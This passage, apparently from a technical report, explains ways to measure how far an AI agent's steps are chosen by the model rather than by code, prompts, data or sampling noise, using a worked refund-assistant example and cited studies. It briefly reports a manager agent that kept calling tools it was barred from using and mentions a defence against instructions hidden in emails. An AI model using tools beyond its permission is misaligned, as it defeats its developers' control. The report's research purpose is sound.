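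y = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + e

where y is the feature's value, μ is a baseline, the next three terms are the shifts associated with the task, the harness and the model, and e is whatever remains. They then subtracted the task and harness shifts. If a harness makes every agent's runs more varied, this removes its effect before anyone compares the models. Including a term for the model in the fit matters too, because otherwise a harness used mostly with one model would absorb that model's habits.

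The researchers calculated how much of the remaining variation lay between models rather than between runs of the same model. For next-step entropy the share was 0.36, the highest of the 31 behavioural features that passed their tests. The feature also had a reliability of 0.98 when they split each model's runs on a task into random halves, and differences between models tended to carry over from one task to another. This is good evidence that next-step variation partly reflects the model, though nearly two thirds of the remaining variation was between runs of the same model.

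It is less clear that the feature measures control flow. A language model labelled each step with one or more of ten kinds of behaviour, including planning, reasoning and executing, based partly on what the agent wrote. An agent that announces a plan before every tool call will get different labels from a silent one, even if both call the same tools in the same order. The labels are also unreliable. When a person labelled 56 of the steps, agreement with the language model was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and for the label "evaluate" it was below chance.

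The formula is itself limited because it gives each harness a single shift for all models. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), which compares 126 framework-model combinations, suggests that this is too simple. In one minimal coding framework, weak models stopped after short sequences, while strong models explored for more than 40 turns. Software that leaves many choices open can affect models quite differently, and an analyst comparing two models should ideally run both on the same tasks in the same harness.

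### Few runs, mixed tasks and long loops

Small samples make entropy estimates too low on average. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves this for any distribution, and *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) finds that the main cause is outcomes missing from the sample. A sample of one run always has a variant entropy of 0. An analyst who saw only ten runs of the refund assistant would have a 60% chance of seeing no refund without a policy check.

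A standard adjustment, the Miller–Madow correction, appears in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023). In bits it is

corrected H = H + (K − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where K is the number of different variants seen and N is the number of runs. Suppose the ten runs include five of *abcdh*, two each of *abceh* and *acbdh*, and one of *abfcdh*. Their entropy is 1.76 bits, and the correction raises it to 1.98, closer to the 1.92 of the full log. With all 100 runs the correction adds only 0.03.

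The correction doesn't work when every run in the sample is different, as often happens on long tasks. Ten such runs have an entropy of 3.32 bits and a hundred have 6.64, so the figure mostly reflects how many runs the analyst collected. Next-step entropy works better because steps recur even when whole runs don't. But looking further back requires more data, because seven activities can form 49 pairs, 343 triples and 2,401 sequences of four. Deng estimates that with only four letters, reliable analysis takes about 300 runs for pairs, 1,500 for triples and 5,000 for sequences of four. By that standard, his 347 runs were enough only for pairs.

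One can estimate how much behaviour is missing from a log by counting the variants that occur only once. Many such variants suggest that others remain unseen. However, *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) warns that a small sample may contain none by chance, and the estimate then wrongly indicates that the log is complete.

Mixing tasks has the opposite effect. Take two scripts, each with its own fixed path. Each has a variant entropy of 0, but a log with equal numbers of runs from both has an entropy of 1 bit. Mixing prompt versions can do the same. The cleanest remedy is to repeat an identical request many times, although even then the tools may return different results. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) splits the total uncertainty in a run accordingly:

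H(actions and responses) = Σ [H(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) + H(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)]

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, oₜ is the response from the tool or environment, and hₜ₋₁ is everything that happened before. The first term measures variety in the agent's actions after identical histories, and the second measures variety in the responses. The first is closer to a measure of self-direction, but a shop will seldom have two customers with identical histories. For ordinary logs, the analyst has to estimate how much of the entropy the recorded facts of each case can explain.

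Long loops can lower next-step entropy and raise variant entropy. Suppose we add to the refund log one run in which the assistant searches 201 times in a row before checking the policy. That run supplies a third of all transitions, nearly all of them from one search to the next, and average next-step entropy falls from 0.74 to 0.60. Variant entropy can rise because each different number of repetitions creates a new variant, so a coded retry that runs between one and twenty times can produce twenty variants on its own. Calculating next-step entropy for each run and then averaging prevents one stuck agent from dominating the result. Collapsing immediate repeats removes the extra variants but also hides real repetition, such as a double refund.

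### Random programs and predictable models

Even if all these biases were corrected, the measures in this section could not show whether a model chose the steps, because they depend only on the recorded sequences. Imagine a program with a hundred cards, 50 marked *abcdh*, 20 *abceh*, 15 *acbdh*, 10 *abfcdh* and 5 *abdh*. It shuffles them, draws one for each customer and runs the steps on the card. After a hundred customers, its log contains the same sequences in the same numbers as the refund log, so every measure gives the same figure, although no model chose a step.

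| System | Action entropy | Next-step entropy | Variant entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund assistant | 2.56 | 0.74 | 1.92 |
| Program that draws cards | 2.56 | 0.74 | 1.92 |
| Model that always chooses *abcdh* | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Script that always runs *abcdh* | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary software sometimes makes random choices. For example, a company testing two versions of a procedure may assign customers to them at random.

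The third row is at least as realistic. A model that considers every option and always picks the same good path has a variant entropy of 0, just like the script. *LEAP* (2026), which tests a way of proposing agents' actions in advance, reports that two runs of the main model alone in each configuration made identical decisions on every task. Training may encourage this consistency. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesizes that agents vary much less in the sequence of tools they call than in the arguments they supply because training on tool use gives a clearer signal about the right procedure.

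An agent can also repeat a bad path. *Align While Search* (2025) tested agents that search rooms for objects, in surroundings that changed from run to run. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, produced only 0.21 distinct action sequences per run, compared with 0.5 for the researchers' own method. In a related test, an agent repeated room-by-room routes from its training in 84.5% of its searches, and more than half of the failures came in those searches. The agent's low variation came from its training, and a log of those routes could look much like the log of a script.

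## Separating the model's choices from rules, data and chance

After reading a customer's request, the refund assistant looked up the order first in 85 runs and checked the policy first in 15. A branch like this can have four explanations. The program may contain a rule, such as checking the policy first when the message mentions damage. The prompt may contain a similar instruction. The inputs may differ in a way that leaves only one sensible step. For example, the assistant can't look up an order if the customer forgets the order number. Finally, the model may have chosen between the two steps when both were possible and neither was prescribed. That choice may just be sampling noise, because a language model's output depends partly on random draws.

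These explanations overlap because a coded rule normally acts on some difference in the input, as does an instruction that begins with "if". It therefore makes sense to check first how well the recorded facts of each run predict the branch, then look for the code or instruction that connects those facts to the branch, and only then examine the remaining variation.

### What the recorded facts explain

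Conditional entropy measures how unpredictable a branch remains once we know some fact about the run:

H(Y | X) = Σ p(x) H(Y | X = x)

Y is the branch, X is the fact, and p(x) is the share of runs in which X has the value x. The analyst groups the runs by the value of X, calculates the entropy of Y within each group, and averages the results, weighted by group size.

In the refund log, 80 runs end in a refund and 20 in a refusal, which gives an outcome entropy of 0.72 bits. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days and the log records the age of each order. If all 80 refunds were for orders within the limit and all 20 refusals were for older ones, each group has only one outcome, so the conditional entropy is 0 and order age accounts for all 0.72 bits. Conditioning on order age also reduces the variant entropy of the whole log from 1.92 bits to 1.20.

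Real logs are usually messier. Say that 82 orders were within the limit and the assistant refused three of them, while it refunded one of the 18 late orders. The conditional entropy is then

0.82 × 0.23 + 0.18 × 0.31 = 0.24 bits

so order age explains two thirds of the uncertainty. The analyst should read the four exceptions in detail, since each may come from a second rule, a supervisor's decision or the model's own judgement.

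Whether the assistant looks up the order or checks the policy first is harder to explain. A split of 85 to 15 gives 0.61 bits, and the order's age can't account for it, because the assistant gets the age only from the lookup. An analyst could test whether facts available before either step, such as whether the message contained an order number, predict which comes first. If none do, the 0.61 bits stay unexplained. Even then, the variation may not come from the model, because the log may be missing a fact that influenced which step came first.

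A conditional entropy of 0 doesn't show whether code or the model made the choice, because a model that read the policy and applied it correctly every time would also produce a value of 0.

The figure can also be low for trivial reasons. A field filled in after the decision, such as the refund amount, predicts the decision perfectly. So does the order number if each run has its own, because every group then contains a single run. Even an irrelevant field will seem to explain a little. The Miller–Madow correction implies that a field with k values reduces the entropy of a two-way branch by about (k − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits by chance, so with 100 runs the day of the week would appear to explain 0.04 bits. One safeguard is to shuffle the field's values among the runs and measure the reduction that remains. Another is to find a rule in half the runs and test it on the other half.

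Searching for such rules by hand is slow when a log has dozens of fields. Decision mining, the discovery of decision rules from event logs, automates the search. Decision trees are a common tool for this, and *Extracting Rules from Event Data for Study Planning* (2023) lists information gain among the ways to build one. Information gain is the reduction from H(Y) to H(Y | X). The algorithm splits the runs by the field with the largest gain, then repeats the process within each group.

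Massimiliano de Leoni and Wil van der Aalst developed a method that aligns the log with a process model and learns a tree for each decision point in the model. According to *Generating Time-Based Label Refinements to Discover More Precise Process Models* (2017), the method can fail if the process model allows too much behavior, because the model may then lack the right decision points. A bare agent loop is an extreme case because it has only one decision point, so a single tree would have to explain lookups, searches and refunds. It is better to learn a separate rule for each situation, for example one for the 70 runs that have just completed *abc*.

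Rules can also change as the log grows. *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (2023) describes a way to monitor learned rules as new runs arrive by tracking their accuracy, the appearance of new data fields, and changes in how often each branch occurs. For an AI system, a sudden drop in accuracy might mean the developers edited the prompt or the provider changed the model.

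### A calculator that ran 290 times

An analyst can also remove differences in the input instead of measuring them. Fournier and colleagues at IBM Research gave their calculator application the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, in all 290 runs. They built the application in CrewAI from three agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. A manager delegates the work, a decomposer splits the expression into single operations, and a calculator carries them out with arithmetic tools.

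They applied two discovery methods to the log. The heuristics miner shows which tool call followed which, and how often. It revealed an unusual path in which the calculator called a tool for evaluating parentheses. The logs showed that the language model had itself put parentheses around parts of the formula. Causal discovery uses the timing of the calls to infer which ones depend on which, and marks each split as a gateway. At an XOR gateway, for example, a run takes exactly one of the branches. This method revealed the manager's use of the arithmetic tools.

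The researchers then classified each gateway as either a decision point, which the specification provides for, or a variation point. They described the gateway in a sentence and had a language model, again Llama 3.3 70B, search the specification for a matching statement.

This was tried on one gateway, XOR_0, where either the calculator or the manager did the addition after the calculator had divided. The language model matched the gateway to an instruction to multiply, divide, add and subtract, in that order, and on that basis identified it as a decision point.

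That answer is wrong by the researchers' own definitions. The instruction specifies which operation follows division, and both branches perform that operation. They differ in which agent does the addition, but the specification also covered that by barring the manager from using tools. XOR_0 is therefore a variation point, and one of its branches breaks a rule. Fournier and colleagues noticed that the match didn't account for the switch between agents and wrote that the developer needed to look at it.

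The wording of their question probably contributed to the error. Any statement that implied the branch or was implied by it qualified, and a long prompt will contain one for most branches. A stricter question would be which statement specifies when to take one branch instead of the other. If none does, the specification has either left the choice open or forbidden one of the options.

Fournier and colleagues first tried to stop the manager from calling tools by giving it an explicitly empty tool list, but it went on calling some. They then rewrote the task to specify that only the calculator should use tools, and the manager's description to specify that it never performs calculations. After that, all tool calls came from the calculator. The empty list was still in place, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new wording would have been enough on its own. The researchers don't say how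 many runs they made after each change, so they could have missed a rare violation.

Larger-scale evidence shows how hard it is to find the instruction behind a step. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,396 questions about agents' actions, some of which ask which policy clause governed an action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right clause 54.3% of the time. It often chose a general statement of what the agent could do instead of the specific requirement, such as getting the customer's confirmation before changing an address.

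The researchers' own method reached 85.9%. It gives a small open model the agent's action and an alternative that omits the point in question, then measures how strongly each passage of the record affects the model's preference between the two. It also accounts for how closely each passage relates to the question. Three small models rank the passages this way, and if they disagree, another model chooses among the top candidates.

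Even 85.9% may overstate how well a method would measure self-direction. Every question in the benchmark has exactly one correct source, so it doesn't test whether a method would recognise a step that no clause governed. A method that always finds some clause would overstate how much the model was following instructions.

### How many runs a branch needs

Fournier and colleagues also calculated whether they had enough runs. To estimate the share p of runs that take a branch, to within a margin of error E, the number of runs that must reach the gateway is

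n = Z² p (1 − p) / E²

where Z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. Only 122 of the 290 runs reached XOR_0. A margin of 5 percentage points would have required 157. With 122 the margin was 5.66 points, which the researchers considered good enough for a simple example. These figures imply that about 14 of the 122 runs took the rarer branch.

This formula is no help with a branch that nobody has seen, since p = 0 gives n = 0. A second rule covers that case. The chance that n runs all miss a branch with a true share of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, so to be 95% confident of seeing it at least once, the analyst needs

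(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05

| True share of the branch | Runs needed to see it at least once |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A run can help rule out an unseen branch at a gateway only if it reaches that gateway. Fewer than half of the calculator's runs reached XOR_0, so Fournier and colleagues estimated that they would need another 418 runs of the whole application to rule out an unseen branch taken 1% of the time there.

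The first formula gives a margin of 7 points for the 15% of refund runs that checked the policy first, so the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 22%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take 196 runs. The second formula gives a 13% chance that a log of 100 runs misses a branch that 2% of runs take. Grouping the runs by a recorded fact makes the problem worse, because each group needs enough runs of its own. In a group of 20 late orders, even a branch that 10% of such runs take has a 12% chance of never appearing.

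### Choice or sampling noise

Some variation usually remains after an analyst has accounted for rules, instructions and recorded facts. Part of it may come from the way language models produce text. The model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software usually draws one at random, favouring those with high scores. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the probability of token i as

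pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is its score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the draw favours high scores. One of their examples is a support agent that can write a call to look up an order or a call to escalate the case. The two calls differ by a few tokens, so a different draw can send the customer to a different department.

Temperature can therefore change the entropy of a branch without any change in the model. Suppose the refund assistant's 85-to-15 split depends on a single token, drawn at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the same scores would give a split of 97 to 3, with an entropy of 0.20 bits. At 2, they would give 70 to 30, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. Anyone comparing the entropy of two systems should check that they ran at the same temperature.

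A temperature of 0 should remove the random draw, since the software then takes the token with the highest score. In practice, runs still differ. One reason, described by Hydari and Iqbal, is that providers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic, and if two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one the software takes.

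*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents vary, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings for each model. With one harness, the success rate of Qwen3-32B varied more between repetitions of the benchmark at temperature 0 than at 0.6, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. However, this measures only where the text first differs, and two runs can word a thought differently and still call the same tool.

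The steps in a trace can also vary because of what happens after the model writes its output. If the model names the order lookup but its output fails a format check, the program may fall back on the policy check. The trace then shows a step that the model didn't name. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the model's output, the action that the program extracted from it, and any retry or guardrail decision, which would make such cases visible.

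Repeating requests helps separate noise from a response to the input. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 requests 20 times each. If three of them always lead to a policy check first and the other 17 always lead to a lookup first, something in the requests determines the order, even if nobody has identified it. If every request leads to a policy check first about 15% of the time, the order is noise. In both cases, the combined log shows a policy check first in about 15% of runs.

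Whether noise counts as self-direction is partly a matter of definition. *LLM-as-Code* (2026), which argues for keeping control flow in code, describes letting a model decide what to do next as "sampling a control-flow edge from a probability distribution". The model's scores made both steps likely, and no rule, instruction or person favoured either, so it is reasonable to attribute the step to the model. But it would be wrong to call it a considered decision, and an auditor may find no reason why the policy was checked first for fifteen customers.

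### The model-named share

Entropy describes how varied the steps are, but not how many of them a model selected. The model-named share counts them directly:

model-named share = steps selected by a model's output when more than one next step was available / all steps

This measure, the share of steps the model selects, was devised for this report and isn't an established one. Suppose code always runs the refund assistant's first step, reading the request, and its last, replying to the customer, while the model selects every step in between by calling one of several tools. Code fixed 200 of the 505 steps in the log, so the model selected 305, or about 60%.

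If the records don't identify what selected 40 of the 305 steps, the analyst should report a range, in this case 265/505 to 305/505, or 52% to 60%. The share also depends on details of the program that the trace doesn't show. If code chose between refund and refusal by comparing dates, 100 of the 305 steps would drop out of the count and the share would be 41%, even though the log would be the same.

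A model can name a step that its prompt dictated, so the share of steps it names is an upper limit on self-direction. If the prompt tells the assistant to check the policy immediately after every lookup, 70 of the policy checks follow that instruction. Excluding those checks lowers the count to 235 steps, or 47%.

The assistant's fitness to the documented path is 0.955, and the model's share of step selections is 60%. Fitness depends only on how well the steps match the documented ones, and the share depends only on what selected them, so high fitness does not imply a nearly scripted system. In the 70 runs that followed the documented path exactly, fitness is 1, yet the model selected three of the five steps.

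| System | Fitness | Model-named share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund assistant | 0.955 | 60% |
| Program that draws the same runs from a pack of cards | 0.955 | 0 |
| Model with the same freedom that always chooses *abcdh* | 1 | 60% |
| Script that always runs *abcdh* | 1 | 0 |

When fitness is high, a low share means that code keeps the system on its path. A high share means that the system stays on the path only as long as the model keeps choosing it, and a new version of the model might not.

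### Related measures

Several published measures resemble the model-named share. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what models could select by tracing where their outputs go in the source code of 40 open-source agent systems. Of 917 outputs, 48% can affect which operations run or can themselves run as code. Among software engineering agents, the figure ranges from 0% to 100%. These percentages don't show what happened in any particular run.

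An output can also affect a branch in ways the developers didn't intend. STORM, one of the research agents in the study, prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". If the reply is "no" in lower case, STORM accepts the topic. An analyst whose log contained only the acceptance would wrongly conclude that the model had approved the topic.

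Other measures count the decisions that people make. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) divides the number of mandatory human approvals by the number of consequential decisions in a workflow. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) combines an agent's initiative with how much it depends on outside decisions once it has a task. The approval ratio would be 0 for both the refund assistant and the card-drawing program if neither needed human approval, although only one of them uses a model to select steps.

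*Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest equivalent to the model-named share. Fu and colleagues built an agent for a competition in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. The agent's moves come from code, from fitted statistical models, or from a language model that chooses among legal moves prepared by the code. They calculated the share of recorded actions that each of the three selected, excluding messages but keeping actions they couldn't classify in the total. Unlike the model-named share, their ratio counts an action even if no other was available.

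In an early period of development, the language model selected 189 of 2,468 actions (7.66%), nearly all of them decisions about whether to buy a product in the persuasion game. A coding agent then replaced these decisions with fixed rules, and in the following period the language model selected 44 of 54,711 actions (0.08%). The code could always supply a move, so Fu and colleagues could also compare the language model's choices with the code's. Of the 233 actions the language model selected in the two periods, only 10 differed from what the code would have done.

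## Testing how much of a run could be a fixed program

Unlike Fu and colleagues' bargaining agent, most agents have no code that could make their moves for them. An analyst can try to write such code afterwards by turning the recorded runs into a program, then count the decisions that still need a model. A low count shows that the task needed little self-direction, but the model may still have chosen every step itself, even though a script could have done the job.

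*Discovering executable routine specifications from user interaction logs* (2021) looks for office routines that software robots could take over. Its method treats a recorded step as deterministic only if a robot could compute the step's input from earlier steps or the user could supply it in advance. In a sample log of student records, for instance, the country of residence always determines whether the worker enters "Domestic" or "International". Work can be repetitive and still not be programmable. The paper gives the example of a worker who fills in the same web form 100 times with details from phone calls, which a robot would have no way to get.

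### From traces to a program

*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) applies a similar test to agents. A language model does most of the analysis by following a written procedure. It first groups runs with the same purpose, based on their requests and tool calls. Each group needs at least three runs, because a single run mixes what the task requires with how one agent worked that out.

The next stage removes retries and exploration. The procedure compares the arguments of repeated calls, because a count alone can't separate retries from calls that should stay. If the arguments change slightly until a call succeeds, it treats the earlier calls as retries and keeps only the last one. If the arguments are clearly different, as in one search per song, it keeps all the calls. If the page number rises from 0 to 2 while the query stays the same, it turns the calls into a loop. It also removes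 lookups whose results aren't used later, such as reading a tool's documentation.

The procedure then looks for dependencies between the remaining calls. It records that call B depends on call A only if A is the only possible source of a value in B's arguments. This requires ruling out the user's message, fixed settings, default values and every other earlier call. If another source is plausible, the procedure marks the dependency as "suspected", and the program doesn't have to keep the two calls in order.

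Each argument also gets a label for its origin: a constant, a value the user supplied, a copy of an earlier result, or a value computed from an earlier result. Code can fill in all four kinds. A model still has to choose any other argument at run time.

### Why order doesn't show dependence

Two calls can be next to each other in a trace because the second used the first one's result, because the agent did two unrelated things in succession, or because the first call was a failed attempt. A call can also depend on a much earlier one. In one of El Yadouni and Li's examples, an agent logged in with a password it had fetched nine calls earlier.

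They measured the difference on 3,350 synthetic conversations about travel, each with a reference plan in code that shows the true dependencies, 15,775 in total. A simple version of the dependency rule, which needs no language model, had a precision of 0.928 (the share of reported dependencies that are real) and a recall of 0.943 (the share of real dependencies that it found). Treating every pair of consecutive calls as a dependency gave a precision of only 0.584. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.711, compared with 0.936 for the rule.

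The comparison somewhat favours the rule. The test data replaced each variable with a token that stayed the same wherever the variable appeared. These tokens indicated that a value came from an earlier call, so the rule only had to identify which call. The adjacency method had only the order of the calls as input.

The simple rule also usually leaves several possible origins for a token. It excludes any earlier call that had the token among its own arguments, which leaves 8.2 candidates on average, and then picks the most recent. When the researchers picked a candidate at random instead, precision fell to 0.403. When they accepted a dependency only if a single candidate remained, precision was perfect but recall fell to 0.071. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from picking the most recent candidate, which depends on the order of the calls.

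The full procedure can also use the type of value each call returns. It had a precision and recall of 0.992 on a sample of 250 dependencies. However, this result comes from a single run by a language model whose version El Yadouni and Li didn't record, and they haven't released the individual answers.

### Other reconstructions of dependency

Tracing a value is much easier when the log contains tool outputs. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) uses them to turn a trace into a graph of calls and the data passed between them. If a later call mentions a file name, web address or identifier from an earlier result, the software adds an exact link. Weaker matches, such as a shared search term, remain candidates. A language model can then propose changes, which the software accepts only if they respect the order of events and the format of the graph. The three kinds of link stay distinguishable,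 so an analyst measuring self-direction could use only the exact ones. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 true dependencies in 10 traces by hand but have not yet published accuracy figures.

Even an exact match is limited evidence. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) grades each dependency as observed in the trace, declared by extra logging, or inferred from an assumption, and points out that an observed dependency shows only that two steps used the same resource. The second step may not have relied on the first. Zhao also tested whether recovered dependencies help predict failed runs. They did no better than fake ones that gave each step the same number of dependencies but on different earlier steps. Two of the four features in the test could not change when the dependencies did, so this result doesn't show that the recovered dependencies were wrong.

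These methods mostly explain where a call's arguments came from. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also tries to explain why the agent called that tool. The system, built to block malicious instructions hidden in emails or web pages, converts a trace into three graphs. The control-flow graph shows the order of execution and links each choice of tool to the prompts or results that led to it. The data-flow graph links each argument to its source, and the program dependency graph combines both kinds of dependency. For example, if a user asks the agent to send a reminder to everyone attending a meeting, the choice of the email tool depends on the user's request, while each recipient's address depends on an earlier lookup.

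AgentArmor's graphs cover what happened in one run, while the dependency graphs that AgentFlow extracts from source code include every permitted route. The link from a request to a choice of tool is closer to what an analyst of self-direction wants, but it is the least certain kind of link because a language model infers it from the trace. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the inference may be wrong.

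### A payment request and a playlist

El Yadouni and Li compiled one task, requesting money through the payment app Venmo, into a program. They used traces from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. These traces record each call's arguments but not its output, so the procedure had to infer where values came from. In three runs, the agent made 34 calls, about half of them to look up documentation. The compiled program needs 11 calls if the user is already logged in.

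Where to look up the recipient was the one decision left for a model. The agent had found the recipient among the user's Venmo friends in two runs and in the phone's contacts in the other, and nothing in the traces explained the difference.

To test the program, the researchers withheld each of the three runs in turn and let the program find recipients only in ways that appeared in the other two. It passed 15 of 21 tests, including all seven for both runs that used Venmo friends. On the run that used phone contacts, it passed one test of seven, because neither of the other runs had used contacts and it stopped without requesting money. The researchers transcribed the program by hand and wrote rules to fill in the arguments and replace the remaining decision, so the result doesn't measure the compiler alone.

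They also found that searching the phone's contacts would have worked in all three runs, so a program without that decision could have done the job. A trace shows which route an agent took, but not whether another would have worked, so the task may not need every branch that the compiler leaves to a model.

For another task, updating a Spotify playlist with the songs on a to-do list, TraceCompiler produced no program because it could not determine whether the agent had added the songs or removed them. The log gave both operations the same name and omitted the song identifiers, and the agent had read the documentation for both. Stopping was sensible, since a wrong guess could damage someone's playlist. But the failure was due more to the log than to the task, which a program might handle easily if the log had kept the original names.

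The researchers don't report how often TraceCompiler would succeed across all 56 recurring AppWorld tasks, but they found that documentation lookups and exact repeats made up a median of 51.4% of the calls in those tasks. Removing these calls shortens the program, but a model may have chosen to make them. Compiling therefore discards some choices that the model-named share would count.

### How the count changes with the compiler

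García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, sort the steps of a compiled program by whether code handles the step, a model chooses from a list of options, or a model writes free text. They compiled programs for three AppWorld tasks, using 14 to 17 traces for each.

| Task | Steps in the program | Decisions left to a model | Model calls per run by the original agent |
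| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove songs by release year | 13 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Follow artists in a genre | 20 | 1 | 9.3 |
| Move one alarm and disable the rest | 16 | 2 | 7.7 |

The programs solved all 30 withheld cases, and the agent solved 29. The withheld cases had new users and data but the same requests as the traces, so they don't test how well the programs would handle new wording.

In the three remaining decisions, the model identifies a genre, a type of alarm, and whether the alarm should move earlier or later. Each time, the program continues to the same step whatever the model answers, and later code uses the answer as data. None of the three counts as self-direction as defined here, because the model never picks the next step. Anyone who uses compilation as a measure should therefore count the model's choices of the next step separately from its other work.

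*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern. A coding agent wrote 12 programs, one for each type of data-analysis request in a benchmark. It wrote each program from a template of the request and one recorded run. The programs contain 69 model calls, 49 to interpret the request and 20 to write the reply, and they use rules for every judgement in between.

The count also depends on the compiler and how much evidence it has. When García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled the song task twice more from the same traces, both new programs used a model for a decision that the first had handled in code. All three programs worked. Programs compiled from a single trace solved only 2 of 10 song cases and 4 of 10 alarm cases, because the compiler mistook details of that one request for fixed parts of the task. Sabouri and colleagues also found that programs written from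 the run alone, without the template, failed on new instances. If a program works on withheld cases, the decisions it leaves to a model were enough, but a better compiler might have left fewer.

In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) replay a draft controller over an agent's logs and measure the share of turns at which a few recorded facts already determine what to send. They call this the decidable share, and measuring it doesn't require building a finished program for every task. It was 98% for Claude Opus 5.5 handling simulated telecom support and between 15% and 22% for a coding agent fixing bugs in the SymPy mathematics library.

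An agent can have a high decidable share without following the controller's plan. Opus asked customers about travel only after seven other checks, whereas the controller put that question third. The share can also be low when the next step is easy to choose. For example, writing a patch needs a model even if everyone could have predicted that step.

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that handles faults in a cloud network and uses this kind of evidence to decide when to replace an agent with a fixed workflow. A recurring procedure can move from an agent to a mostly fixed workflow after at least 10 successful runs, if at least 90% of its runs took the same sequence of actions and it meets other safety and testing requirements. It can become fully fixed after another 50 successful runs, further tests and a human review. Over eight months, the share of runs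 that used no model rose from zero to about 45%. One fixed workflow later failed because a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and the system went back to using a model until the new format had proved stable. A successful compilation therefore shows only that a fixed program works under conditions like those in the traces.

### The refund log as a program

The refund log contains no arguments, so we have to assume some. We again suppose that the order's age fully separates refunds from refusals, and that no recorded fact distinguishes the ten runs with a search from the others.

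| Part of the run | Assumed source of its information | Would it compile? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the request (*a*) | customer's message | yes |
| Look up the order (*b*) | order number in the message | yes |
| Check the policy (*c*) | always retrieves the same returns policy | yes |
| Search (*f*) | query wording found nowhere else in the trace | no, a model decides whether to search and writes the query |
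| Choose refund or refusal | order age from the lookup, time limit from the policy check | yes, as a comparison |
| Issue the refund (*d*) or refusal (*e*) | order number from the message, refund amount from the lookup | yes |
| Reply to the customer (*h*) | free text | the step compiles, but a model writes the text |

Under these assumptions, the policy check uses nothing from the order lookup, even though it comes immediately after the lookup in 70 runs. The two can run in either order, so the fifteen *acbdh* runs fit the same program as the regular ones. All 80 refunds depend on the lookup for the amount, although the lookup comes immediately before the refund in only 20 of them.

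The program would always check the policy, so it would add a step to the five *abdh* runs but still pay those customers. To skip the check in those runs, it would need either a recorded fact that explains why it was skipped, such as a low purchase price, or another decision by a model.

The model would then choose only one step in each run, by deciding whether to search. It would select 100 of the program's 510 steps, about 20%, compared with 60% in the original assistant if code ran only the first and last steps there. If all ten searches were for orders with no delivery date and every other order had one, a rule could decide when to search, and a template might supply the query. The model would then select none of the program's steps, but its share in the original assistant would still be 60%, because it did select those steps.

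Missing outputs could make the result misleading. The refund call contains an order number and an amount, neither of which comes from the policy check. If the log doesn't show that the check returned the time limit, the check looks like a lookup whose result was never used, and a compiler might remove it. The five refunds made without a check would seem to confirm that it was unnecessary.

The decisions left over at the end don't prove that a model made choices either. A compiler given the log of the card-drawing program would leave the searches to a model, even though the shuffle had determined them.

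## Checking the verdict by changing the conditions

Two systems that work in entirely different ways can produce the same log. The card-drawing program is an artificial example, but three ordinary designs could also have produced the refund log.

A coded router sorts refund requests by four rules in its program. If the message contains the word "damaged", it checks the policy before looking up the order. It searches if the order has no delivery date, skips the policy check for purchases under $20, and refuses refunds on orders more than 30 days old. A language model writes the replies but selects no steps. An instructed model calls the tools itself, following the same four rules written in English in its prompt. A free model has only a list of tools and the goal of settling refund requests fairly. It developed the same habits without being given the rules, perhaps because a policy check seemed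 unnecessary for a $12 mug.

If the log records all the facts these rules use, and code runs the first and last steps in each system, the measures have the following values.

| Measure | Coded router | Instructed model | Free model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness to the documented path | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Variant entropy | 1.92 bits | 1.92 bits | 1.92 bits |
| Entropy left after the recorded facts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
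| Steps that a compiled program leaves to a model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model-named share | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Model-named share without steps the prompt dictates | 0 | 0 | 60% |

The first four measures depend only on the recorded steps and facts, so they can't differ between the three systems. The model-named share distinguishes the router from the other two if the records show what selected each step. Calculating the last row also requires the prompt, and assumes that the instructed model took those steps because of its instructions.

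### Agents and devices

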